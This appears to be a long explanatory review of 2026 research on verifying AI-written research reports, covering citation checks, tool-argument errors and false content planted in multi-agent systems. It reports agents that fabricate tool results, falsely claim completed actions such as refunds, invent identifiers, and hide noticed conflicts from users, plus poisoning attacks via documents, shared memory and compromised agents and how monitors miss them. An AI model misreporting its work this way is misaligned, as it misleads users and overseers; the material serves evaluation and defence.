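| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

About half of GPT-5.4's citations failed the factual check, even though almost none of its links were broken. A reader who clicks on a few links and finds relevant pages could easily mistake such a report for a reliable one.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, an agent could make. The table gives the share of citations that passed the factual check.

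| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models become overloaded with information and mix up facts from different pages. This is plausible, but the scoring may have contributed. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a report with longer passages per citation would score worse even if equally accurate. The paper also does not report how many citations each percentage is based on, and an agent limited to two tool calls probably cites very few pages. Still, the decline for GPT-5.4 is large enough that an operator should not assume more searching makes a report better supported.

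Newer models still hallucinate when they summarise documents. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that tests how faithfully models summarise a document. In October 2026, the latest releases from four leading companies had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2% on that test. The older GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

### How often the checker is wrong

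Most of these figures depend on a model, or checker, that judges whether a source supports a statement. Researchers test checkers on datasets of text in which people have labelled the unsupported parts. LLM-AggreFact combines 11 of these datasets and has 29,320 claims in its test set. Its usual measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing would score about 50%.

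According to Hobbs and Hinson, whose own system was among the best checkers, these averaged about 79.5% in November 2026. The leading checkers scored between 87% and 91% on RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, but about 60% on ExpertQA, which has questions from specialists in many fields. Many research reports are probably closer to ExpertQA, so a checker's score on RAGTruth may overstate how well it would do on them.

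Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a checker makes. Two commercial checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested each passed about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. A checker with these two rates reversed would have the same balanced accuracy. Given 1,000 statements, of which 100 are unsupported, a checker with the original rates would catch 67 unsupported statements and raise 99 false alarms, while the reversed one would catch 89 and raise 297.

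When the two checkers both rated a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. This covered 5,911 claims, only a fifth of the total. An operator could accept such claims without further checks and check the rest more thoroughly.

Checks that use less computation are less accurate. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, had a small model compute the probability of each sentence with and without the source documents. Zhao and colleagues' request-PMI score makes a similar comparison for tool calls. A sentence whose probability hardly changes probably did not come from the documents. On RAGTruth, this method had an AUROC of 0.72. A larger model that judged each sentence had an AUROC of 0.85 but used about 47 times as much computation. The larger model's AUROC fell to 0.71 on RAGBench, a set of short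 answers to factual questions.

A checker can rank statements well and still badly misestimate the share that are unsupported. The checker that Mulakkayala and colleagues used had an AUROC of 0.88 on RAGTruth. At their threshold, it flagged 2,584 of 6,921 claims (37%), although human annotators had found errors in only 1,206 (17%). It also missed 171 of those 1,206 claims.

An operator who knows a checker's error rates can correct the overall share. Let t be the true unsupported share, s the sensitivity (the share of unsupported statements that the checker flags, also called recall) and c the specificity (the share of supported statements that it passes). The flagged share f combines true and false alarms:

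f = s·t + (1 − c)(1 − t), so t = (f − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

If a checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 15% of statements as unsupported, the true share is (0.15 − 0.05)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10/0.75, or about 13%. In a batch of 3,000 statements, 400 would be unsupported. The checker would flag 320 of those and miss 80. It would also flag 130 of the 2,600 supported statements, for a total of 450 flags.

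For the commercial checkers, with a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 89%, the same flagged share of 15% corresponds to a true share of only 7%. Even a report with no unsupported statements would have about 11% of its statements flagged. Sensitivity and specificity vary so much between datasets that the operator has to measure both on labelled examples of similar text. The correction applies only to the total and does not show which flags are wrong.

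### Weighting the evidence and repairing the report

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a check for multi-agent systems that investigate computer failures. In these systems, specialist agents query monitoring tools and an orchestrator combines their findings into a report. The check gives some kinds of evidence more weight than others, and the resulting score determines what the system does next.

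A judge model first sorts the claims into four groups. A claim can be grounded in the evidence, ungrounded, contradicted, or complementary, which means that it offers a valid alternative without conflicting with the other claims. The judge also records the type of evidence. A direct match with a tool's output has a weight of 1, for example, and an inference has a weight of 0.6. The score is

S = (G + K) / (G + K + U + ρX),

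where G, K, U and X are the total weights of the grounded, complementary, ungrounded and contradicted claims. The default value of ρ is 0.5.

One of Kamelhar's examples is a report with five claims:

| Claim | Group | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use reached 97% at 14:02 | Grounded | 1.00 |
| Requests dropped at the same time | Grounded | 0.95 |
| A network problem is also plausible | Complementary | 0.85 |
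| A runaway background job is the likely cause | Ungrounded | 0.60 |
| The overload was brief | Contradicted | 0.60 |

The score is (1.95 + 0.85)/(1.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.30) = 2.80/3.70, or about 0.76. At 0.80 or above, the system releases the report. Between 0.65 and 0.80, as here, it rewrites the report from the same evidence, which takes one more call to a model. Below 0.65, it revises the plan and sends specialists to gather more evidence, which takes far more computation. By default, it does this at most twice before releasing the report with a warning.

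Kamelhar includes contradicted claims so that they affect the score, but oddly, they lower it less than ungrounded claims do unless ρ is 1, the highest value the method allows. If the claim that the overload was brief were ungrounded instead of contradicted, the denominator would be 4.00 and the score would fall to 0.70. Deleting both bad claims would raise the score to 1, so this measure also rewards saying less.

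The test results are mixed. Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a set of short claims with evidence from Wikipedia, instead of on real computer failures. On 200 claims, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, GSAR labelled only 24% of the false ones as contradicted. An existing checker that used the same judge gave low scores to 63% of them, and another that had been trained on FEVER gave low scores to all of them. Kamelhar points out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to GSAR, because GSAR can also put a false claim in the ungrounded group.

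In a harder test, a model wrote summaries with deliberate overstatements. The method approved from 12% of them, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, to 68%, with GPT-5.4. A separate model rated the faithfulness of 50 of the summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged, and its ratings had a correlation of −0.24 with the score. With so few summaries, the true correlation could be zero, but a useful score should have a clearly positive one, as this score did for single claims (0.53). One reason for the poor result was that GPT-5.4 often gave credit for statements such as "the passages do not mention X" in summaries that also contained fabrications.

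These tests show that an operator who changes the judge model has to set the thresholds again. They simulated the repairs, so they did not measure whether rewriting or further research improves a report.

Kamelhar recommends checking only the combined report, arguing that the system's design ensures that the specialist agents' outputs are supported by evidence. Hirsch and colleagues' results suggest that this is bad advice for agents that write notes, since their researcher agents made mistakes in about 50% to 70% of sentences. GSAR's judge also receives the specialists' outputs as evidence, so it may treat a fabricated note as support for the sentence that repeats it.

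### Degrees of support

*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) argues against treating support as a yes-or-no matter. The researchers asked four commercial systems for the revenue of a fictional company, given a report that stated its "total revenue". One system quoted the figure, $847.2 million, and another rounded it to "over $847 million". A third called it simply "revenue", which may not be what the user had in mind. All of these answers have support, but they change the source in different ways. If the user asks whether the company is doing well, a system also has to decide what counts as doing well, which it cannot learn from the report.

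They propose labelling each statement as a quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction, an induction or an inference that depends on an assumption. These labels would help when a checker flags a sound inference as an error. Suppose one page gives the buses' normal range as 250 km and another gives the 32% loss. The statement that the range falls to 170 km follows by arithmetic, but a checker that reads one passage at a time would probably flag it because the number appears on neither page. The statement that the buses cannot serve a 180 km route in January also assumes very cold days and no charging along the way, so a reader has more reason to question it.

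Existing checkers differ in how strict they are. Onweller and colleagues counted a citation as a failure if the judge was uncertain. The prompt that Hirsch and colleagues adapted for their support tests gives its highest rating if the documents support "most information" in a statement, so a statement with one wrong detail could pass.

Sarkar and colleagues have not yet built or tested their set of labels, and they acknowledge that people may apply a long list of categories inconsistently. An alarm also needs a threshold, because the system must either hold or release each report. The labels may be more useful to a person investigating a flag, who could clear simple arithmetic quickly and look harder at claims that rest on assumptions.

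### Misleading reports with full support

A report with an unsupported share of 0% can still mislead, for instance by copying a figure that the transit agency mistyped. Bouke notes that the method does not flag a sentence that is faithful to a wrong passage, and neither does any other check that treats its sources as correct. A report can therefore also pass when an agent copies a wrong value from a tool or reads a page that someone has altered on purpose.

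The share also doesn't measure what a report leaves out. Suppose the transit agency's page also says that buses with a separate fuel-burning heater lose only 12% of their range, but the researcher doesn't mention this. Every statement in the report may be supported, but the city could still reject electric buses over a loss of range that a heater would largely prevent. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which draws on experts' assessments of answers about academic papers, distinguishes major omissions, such as ignoring a whole paper, from subtle ones. Subtle omissions can be just as harmful because the answer looks informative enough.

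Checkers may need explicit instructions to look for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a model that checks AI-written clinical notes against transcripts. Its prompt told it not to flag information that was in the transcript but missing from the note. Deleting this instruction did not help, but telling the model to look for omissions did.

Research reports are harder to check for omissions, because their sources contain far more than any report should include. The evaluation in *Thomson* handles this with a separate measure of completeness. For each query, people do their own research and list the items that a good report must contain, along with others that would be helpful. An item scores 1 if the report addresses it, 0.5 if it does so partly, and 0 if it omits or contradicts it. The measure is

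completeness = (R + H) / (number of required items + H),

where R and H are the total scores for the required and helpful items.

If a report fully addresses six of eight required items and partly addresses another, R is 6.5 and completeness is 6.5/8, or 0.81. If it also covers two helpful items, completeness rises to 8.5/10, or 0.85. Leaving out a helpful item never lowers the score.

This works for evaluation, but nobody can research every new request by hand while the system runs. A planner agent could write the list instead, and AI-Q's planner already produces criteria for its reports. Checking a report against such a list would reveal items that the researchers or the writer dropped, but not those that the planner overlooked.

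## An answer faithful to the wrong tool result

Checking an answer against its sources does not help if the agent looked up the wrong thing. Suppose the cold-weather researcher in the bus example queries a database of vehicle tests for days with a maximum temperature of −5 °C, but the minus sign gets lost and the database receives 5. It returns a loss of 14%, which is the right answer to that query. The researcher copies 14% into its note, and a program that compares the note with the database's reply finds the figure there. No step produces an error message, because the mistaken query is still a valid one.

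*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measures how often such a mistake reaches the final answer. The study covers 33,583 runs by 13 agents with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Every tool except the calendar gives a reply that depends only on the call's arguments, so a program can work out afterwards what the right reply would have been.

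### One wrong argument

In the main experiment, the same model did each task twice, once normally and once with interference. In the第二 run, a program intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London, another patient's number, or a date 180 days off. The agent received the reply to the altered call and carried on. It could discover the change only from that reply, because the program altered the call after the agent had written it.

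Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose 22.0 percentage points, from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. Only the altered run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the normal run was wrong in 47. Those 47 pairs give a rough idea of how much two runs of the same task can differ even without the alteration.

The average includes many runs in which the altered argument could do no harm, because the agent called no tool or its calls failed. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none failed validation, errors rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened in the altered run, so the increase is not a clean estimate of the alteration's effect. Still, in the altered runs the agents failed 186 (67%) of the 277 tasks in this group that they solved in the normal runs.

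After the change, error rates rose by 25 to 36 points in five of the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini seemed almost unaffected, with rises of 0.6 and 2.9 points, but Gemini ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and GPT-4o-mini ran none in 95. A test like this can make a model that does not use its tools look robust, because a wrong argument cannot mislead it.

In 157 of the 286 pairs where only the altered run was wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 135 of those 157, its answer contained values that the right reply does not support, as in the bus example. In another 39 pairs, the agent declined to answer, which a user would at least notice.

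The experiment measures what happens after a wrong argument, not how often agents produce one. Agents do produce wrong arguments on their own. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent asked to report on defects at one station of a simulated factory. The agent made up a plausible identifier for the station, the query returned no rows, and the agent reported that quality was excellent. In a later test with tools that accepted any text as an argument, the model made up 43% of the identifiers it used.

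### Checking the record and checking the request

A check against the agent's own record uses the replies the agent received as evidence. After the substitution, that record contains the weather in Manchester, so a temperature copied from it counts as supported.

Protecting the record of tool calls from tampering does not stop an agent from faithfully reporting a wrong result. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that signs a receipt for every tool call and compares the agent's statements with the receipts. On constructed examples, it detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never took place, and 98.7% of the claims it rated as fully verified were correct. Basu points out that wrong data from a tool still gets a valid receipt, and the right data for the wrong city presumably would too.

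Gurram's validator starts from the user's request instead. A program works out which calls the request requires and what the right replies are. An answer counts as correct only if it passes four tests:

- The agent ran every required tool, in the required order.
- The arguments that the tools actually received match the request.
- Any change to stored data, such as a new appointment, is the one the user asked for.
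- The answer includes every required value, and each value in it comes from the right replies, the request or a simple calculation.

An answer based on the weather in Manchester fails the test of arguments and usually the test of values as well.

The validator disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 18 of 85 runs. Gurram compared these runs with the correct replies and found that the validator was right on 16 and the other two were ambiguous. The annotators had seen only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they could not tell whether a temperature was right. Gurram wrote the validator's rules while looking at some of the same data, which may have inflated its accuracy, but changing any one of 20 rules moved its overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points. The benchmark's own answer key was also unreliable, because it contradicted the request in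 360 of 945 tasks.

The validator cannot serve as a runtime monitor because it needs the correct replies, which a live system doesn't have. But comparing the arguments with the request requires only the request and a log of the calls. Gurram tried such a check on stored runs and found that it separated altered runs from normal ones, partly because the substituted arguments were designed to differ from the request. In real use, the check would have more trouble with arguments that the request does not state, such as an identifier that the agent has to look up first.

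### Why the judges missed most of the effect

Gurram also had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini judge the same pairs and took their majority verdict. A third method counted an answer as correct if it shared certain words with the benchmark's reference text. The table shows the rise in errors under each method, in percentage points.

| Scoring method | All pairs | Altered call ran cleanly |
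|---|---|---|
| Validator | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Three judges | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| Word matching | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The judges' figure for all pairs is small enough to be due to chance. The judges compared each answer with the reference text, which describes the task without giving the answer. A report of 31 °C in Mumbai fits "Weather analysis for Mumbai" whether the tool looked up Mumbai or Delhi. They also marked about two thirds of the answers wrong in both kinds of run, so few verdicts changed.

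Judges that read the whole run can do better, but only if the record contains something that contradicts the false result. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) altered tool results in a simulated shop and airline and tested whether automated methods could detect when an agent relied on them. One method told a language model what evidence would refute the false result. It caught 93% of the cases where this evidence appeared before the agent used the result, but only 9% of the cases where the evidence never appeared. It also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had received a false result but not relied on it. A program that checked the format of the tools' replies caught no cases.

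A monitor with access to the record may still miss false claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs. In 36% of the failed runs, the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, that had not taken place. Five judge models distinguished these runs from successful ones with an AUROC of at most 0.65, even when some also received the full task specification. Advani found that the judges put too much weight on confident closing messages. A simple word-frequency classifier reached about 0.83 on new tasks, but it needed labelled runs and fell to 0.69 or less when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

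### Answers with no tool result behind them

Some agents reported tool results when no tool had run. In Gurram's altered runs, the share of such answers ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These figures are lower bounds because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases a judge model identified.

The software around the models caused much of this. An agent was supposed to write an action, wait for the software to run the tool, and then read the reply, but the software did not stop the model after the action. If the model went on to write a final answer, the software accepted it and ended the run without calling the tool. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model called no tool, the model had written an action and a final answer together. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs with this software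 and in 93.5% with its built-in function calling.

Simulated tools probably did not cause the problem. In a smaller test on other tasks, four OpenAI models invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

An operator can prevent most of these answers by stopping the model after each action, or by rejecting a final answer that arrives before the tool has run. Prevention is harder when the tool runs but returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash such replies. The model invented a value or a false excuse 45.3% of the time when the reply had the status "ok" but the value was redacted, and never when the reply reported an error.

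The rate across all types of failure was 14.1%. It fell to 0.9% when Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line before its answer stating whether retrieval had succeeded. A program can read this line and hold every answer where it reports a failure or is missing. The line would probably not help with the bus query, because 14% looks like a usable value.

Some newer models handle missing tools better. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task whose required tool was unavailable. One model made up the result without calling any tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was missing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed.

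### A monitor that mostly answered less

Gurram also tested a runtime monitor that reads only the record of the run and takes about seven millionths of a second. It has three rules:

- Withhold the answer after a second tool error.
- Log words that express uncertainty, without acting on them.
- Withhold the answer if it contains a number that no tool returned.

On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered that share to 37.1% (0.665 × 55.8%), so only about 4 of the 23 points came from the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold. Of the answers it let through, 49% were still wrong.

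The two rules that withheld answers performed very differently:

| Reason for withholding | Answers withheld | Wrong without the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Second tool error | 139 | 85% |
| Number that no tool returned | 62 | 24% |
| Random choice | – | 56% |

Tool errors were a useful warning. The number rule did worse than chance, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

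Even the error rule's usefulness came from a flaw in the set-up. Gurram's software did not tell the agents which arguments the tools expected, so many calls failed. In a replay of runs where the agents had this information, the rule applied to only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random abstention.

These results used the word-matching labels, and the monitor performs worse under the validator's labels. On the 475 tasks the validator could score, GPT-4o-mini answered 144 (30%) correctly without the monitor. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. The model had got 100 of these wrong without the monitor, whereas a random selection of 186 tasks would have contained about 130 errors. Of the 289 answers the monitor let through, 41 (14%) were right.

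Gurram attributes part of this to variation between the separate runs that produced the monitored and unmonitored answers. But random variation alone should bring the number of errors closer to 130, not below it. One possible reason is that the monitor lets through many answers for which no tool ran, and the validator counts these as wrong.

The monitor did no better than random abstention on three open-weight models either. It also could not detect altered arguments, because the altered calls ran normally. The error rule applied to 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

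### Newer models

Most of the models in Gurram's study are now old, and the paired experiment included only seven of them. The size of the effect also depends on the tools and software. When the agents could see which arguments the tools expected, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

Newer models still rely on wrong tool results, although the tests that show this altered the results, not the tool-call arguments. In SSCBench, He and colleagues tested versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, as well as Claude Sonnet 5. When a flight record gave a return date before the outbound flight, the agents used that return date in all 149 runs.

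In another SSCBench test, the airline's tool reported success but did not change the reservation. The agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation again in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never looked it up again and relied on the false report in all 30. A second lookup is therefore an easy defence against this error, but it would not correct a wrong argument if the agent repeated the same query.

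Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted false values in web search results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the false values in roughly half their answers. Even on questions they had answered correctly without a search, they did so at least a third of the time.

Models sometimes detect the problem without warning the user. When two Qwen models repeated a false calculation, a conflict had already come up in their reasoning about 90% of the time. In the main tests, on 14 other models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning.

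A probe on the activations of three open-weight models also separated true from false calculations, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. But half of the false results had the wrong sign, which made them easier to recognise, and models can often do the arithmetic themselves. A probe would probably do much worse on a database figure the model has never seen.

### When a second agent receives the result

Gurram tested single agents, so I am inferring what would happen in a multi-agent system. In the bus example, the writer would receive the note "range falls 14% on days below −5 °C" without the query behind it. It could state the figure with high confidence, and ten drafts would probably agree on it. Every sentence in the report could match the notes, and the notes would match the database's reply. To find the error, someone would have to compare the researcher's assignment with the query the database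 received.

The writer might still question the figure if it had reason to expect a larger loss, but Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that agents often accept what other agents report. In one test, an agent summarised documents from a sub-agent's summaries and repeated planted false claims 40.1% of the time. When agents answered questions about long texts from a sub-agent's reading report, the rate was 94.7%. The summaries in the first test were prepared in advance, so the agent could not have learned more by questioning the sub-agent.

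An operator may be able to estimate the risk by testing each agent separately. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared normal runs with runs containing an introduced error in six types of multi-agent system. They measured how each agent's output changed when its input contained errors, and combined these measurements to predict how strongly the whole system would react. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed reactions.

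The likely remedy is to pass the query along with the result. If the researcher's note included the arguments that the database received, a program could compare "5" with the "−5" in the planner's assignment before the writer used the figure. For the most important figures, a second agent could write its own query from the assignment, since repeating the researcher's query would return 14% again.

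## False content planted in an agent or a source

The lost minus sign in the bus query was an accident, but somebody could also plant a wrong figure on purpose and choose one that looks plausible. Suppose an intruder wants the city to keep its diesel buses. The transit agency's table gives a 32% loss of range on days below −5 °C, and the intruder wants the report to say 52%. The false figure can enter at three places:

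- A document that the agents read. The intruder changes the number on the transit agency's page.
- Shared memory, a store of notes that agents write and later agents search. The intruder gets a note with the 52% figure into it, and the note turns up in every later job on electric buses.
- A compromised agent. The cold-weather researcher reads 32% and reports 52%, because the intruder controls its instructions or its output.

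### How far one change spreads

In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) measured how a planted change grows as it passes through a multi-agent system. They built a simulated financial service with seven specialist agents for tasks such as risk, fraud and compliance checks. A router decides which agents to call for each request, and a final step approves or rejects it. They ran each request twice from the same database state, once normally and once with a planted change, such as a lower risk rating or a different destination account.

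For each agent, they scored how far its output in the altered run departed from its output in the normal one. The score averages the ratings of two language models and a rule-based comparison of numbers, names, wording and verdicts. The amplification is

H_global / H_local,

where H_local adds up the scores of the agents that the attack targeted, and H_global adds up the scores of all the agents that took part.

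In one scenario, the financial analyst reports a false stock price. The analyst's score averaged 0.16 and the total for all agents was 0.55, so the amplification was 0.55/0.16 = 3.44. The other agents together contributed 0.39, more than twice as much as the attacked analyst.

The measure does not subtract the ordinary difference between two normal runs, so some of that 0.39 may be harmless rewording. It also falls automatically as the number of targets rises. If six agents all departed equally from their normal outputs, the amplification would be 6 with one target and 2 with three.

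The table gives averages over three scenarios for each type of attack. It includes results for IntegrityGuard, a checker that Rahman and colleagues designed. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, and the checker on the newer GPT-5.4 nano.

| Where the change entered | Amplification, no defence | Got through, no defence | Got through, IntegrityGuard | Harmless requests completed, IntegrityGuard | Got through, random blocking |
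|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3.9 | 58% | 25% | 67% | 39% |
| Several agents | 1.5 | 69% | 12% | 60% | 41% |
| Shared context | 1.6 | 71% | 5% | 67% | 48% |
| Delayed or stored in memory | 1.5 | 60% | 8% | 88% | 53% |

An attack counted as getting through if the change took effect and the system completed the task without refusing or blocking it, so the final decision could still be right. In the stock-price scenario, 44% of attacks got through, but the average damage was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Delayed and stored changes did the most damage, at 0.49, although the percentages imply only 16 or 17 such attacks per scenario.

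Rahman and colleagues estimate that without a defence, the final answer hid the manipulation in 94% to 98% of cases, so an operator who reads only that answer would miss nearly all of it. In one run, the customer-service agent sent money to the wrong account and then told the customer that it had gone to the right one.

### What the integrity checker compares

IntegrityGuard is a language model that reads each specialist's assignment, tool calls, tool results and final output before the output goes any further. It looks for three faults:

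- R: the agent worked on a different subject from the one assigned, such as another customer's account.
- C: the output contradicts the tool results on the same subject.
- P: the agent obeyed an instruction that somebody had planted in its material.

It also checks whether the agent has already reported the problem itself (A). The output is unsafe if

(R or C or P) and not A.

The checker replaces an unsafe output with a blocking message that gives the reason.

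IntegrityGuard blocks many harmless requests, so the last column of the table gives a random-abstention baseline, which is roughly the share of attacks that would get through if the checker blocked them at the same rate as harmless requests. IntegrityGuard beats this baseline in every row, most clearly for changes to shared context. However, the average for single agents includes one case where it did no better than random blocking. When the risk agent reported too low a rating, 50% of attacks got through, compared with about 49% for random blocking, and only 56% of harmless requests succeeded. Perhaps the checker has trouble telling a planted rating from a lenient one because ratings are partly a matter of judgement.

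Amplification can be a misleading measure of a defence. In the stock-price scenario, IntegrityGuard cut the amplification ratio from 3.44 to 1.52, but the total departure from normal stayed at 0.55. The ratio fell because the targeted agent's score rose from 0.16 to 0.36, presumably since a blocking message differs a lot from the agent's usual output.

The good result for shared context probably depends on how the changes were made. HARP's software makes them while the system runs, so the record can still contain the true value. If an intruder had changed the transit agency's page beforehand, the researcher's record would have 52% in both the table and the note, and IntegrityGuard would find no contradiction.

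### A model of how false claims spread

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, describes the spread of false claims with equations that give confidence a central role. The first is a false-claim rate for each agent, weighted by confidence:

H = Σ cₖhₖ / Σ cₖ,

where cₖ is the agent's confidence in claim k, and hₖ is 1 if the claim is false and unsupported and 0 otherwise. If an agent makes three claims with confidence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the first is false, H is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. Without the weights it would be 0.33.

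The second equation gives the probability that one agent adopts another's claim:

P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S).

Here c is the source's confidence, D is how much the two agents disagree, S is the source's influence in the network, and the β values set the weight of each. The function σ turns any number into a probability. With all three weights at 2, D at 0.2 and S at 0.5, a claim stated with confidence 0.9 has a 92% chance of adoption. At confidence 0.3, the chance is 77%.

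The model then treats false claims like an infection:

H(t + 1) = P·H(t) + ε,

where H(t) lists every agent's false-claim rate in round t, P is now a table of how strongly each agent affects each other one, and ε stands for new errors. Adding up the influences on each agent and averaging the sums gives a reproduction number. If each agent takes over false claims from two neighbours with a strength of 0.4 each, the number is 0.8 and the claims die out. With five such neighbours it is 2.0 and they multiply.

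Jamshidi tested six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max with 1,317 factual questions. Under attack, the reproduction number was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring, 1.13 when every agent was connected to every other, and 1.21 when a few hubs linked the rest.

The defence has three parts. An external verifier checks the claims. Each agent then receives a trust weight of 1/(1 + λH), where H is its false-claim rate, so with λ = 5, an agent with a rate of 20% has half the influence of one that makes no false claims. The system also disconnects any agent whose rate exceeds a limit, and a limit of 20% worked best. Together, the three parts cut the false-claim rate from 11.8% to 7.2%, compared with 8.9% for the verifier alone, and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%.

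The trust weights and the limit also depend on the verifier, because it supplies H. When Jamshidi randomly reversed or otherwise disturbed 30% of its verdicts, the false-claim rate rose to 11.9% and the benefit disappeared. In the worst case, an attacker had biased the verifier towards accepting false claims, and the rate reached 16.4% without the defence and 9.2% with it.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. The paper defines amplification as the false-claim rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first. For the biased verifier, the round-by-round rates give 0.164/0.089 = 1.84, but the reported amplification is 1.45. One table shows false claims becoming steadily rarer as confidence rises, but another shows them in 13.7% of high-confidence outputs and 4.1% of medium-confidence ones. The direction of the main result is plausible, but its exact size is doubtful.

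*From Spark to Fire* fits a similar model to real message logs and adds a recovery rate, the chance that an agent drops an adopted error in a given round. The best-fitting rates were between 0 and 2.5%, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves. One planted error reached every agent in five of six popular frameworks, some of which had a reviewer agent. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator always infected the whole system, but one planted in a worker reached only 10% to 16% infection. If an operator can closely check only one agent's messages, the coordinator is the obvious choice.

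### What each signal registers

The table lists how each of the three signals should respond at each entry point, and whether that expectation comes from a measurement or from reasoning about how the signal works.

| Entry point | Confidence | Disagreement between agents | Unsupported-claim share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered document | No warning (measured) | No warning if all agents read it (inferred) | No warning (inferred) |
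| Shared memory | No warning (inferred) | No warning if all agents search it (inferred) | No warning if memory counts as a source (inferred) |
| Compromised agent | Falls on average across the team (measured) | Rises, but less in a test with two colluding agents (measured) | Rises if the checker sees the agent's evidence (measured with a related check) |

False content is hardest for these monitors to detect when it comes from an altered document, because the document supports the false claim, the model states it confidently, and every agent that read the document agrees. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, tested confidence signals with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that answered questions from five retrieved documents. When they replaced two of the five with false ones, the model assigned higher probabilities to the words of its answers, and ten repeated samples resembled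 one another more closely. Token confidence and self-consistency therefore both made the poisoned answers look safer than the clean ones.

The model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input, concentrated on the false documents. A classifier based on this pattern separated poisoned runs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 from a single answer. But it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals. The questions also required facts from several documents, so a clean run would spread its attention across them. The bus question needs only one table, so attention might be just as concentrated in a clean run.

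*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tests the effect of planting false passages in a system that answers questions about British building rules. Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3. The model's confidence ratings for its own answers also became much less well calibrated.

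The thesis also tested a checker that compares each sentence of an answer with the evidence it cites. In the main tests, the checker never found a contradiction. It only flagged sentences as unconfirmed, including sentences in honest answers. With all the thesis's defences switched on, it withheld 76% of answers overall and 73% of answers to questions that had not been attacked.

In both studies, genuine passages remained in the model's input next to the false ones, so a program that compared the sources could have found a conflict. Comparing sources seems a better use of disagreement than polling agents that all read the same material. It would fail if the altered page were the only source, and it can fail when a false document explains the conflict away. In three of the thesis's cases, a planted notice falsely claimed that a new amendment had replaced the true value. All 18 answers repeated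 the claim. Many also gave the true value, labelled as out of date, and the automatic scoring counted those answers as correct.

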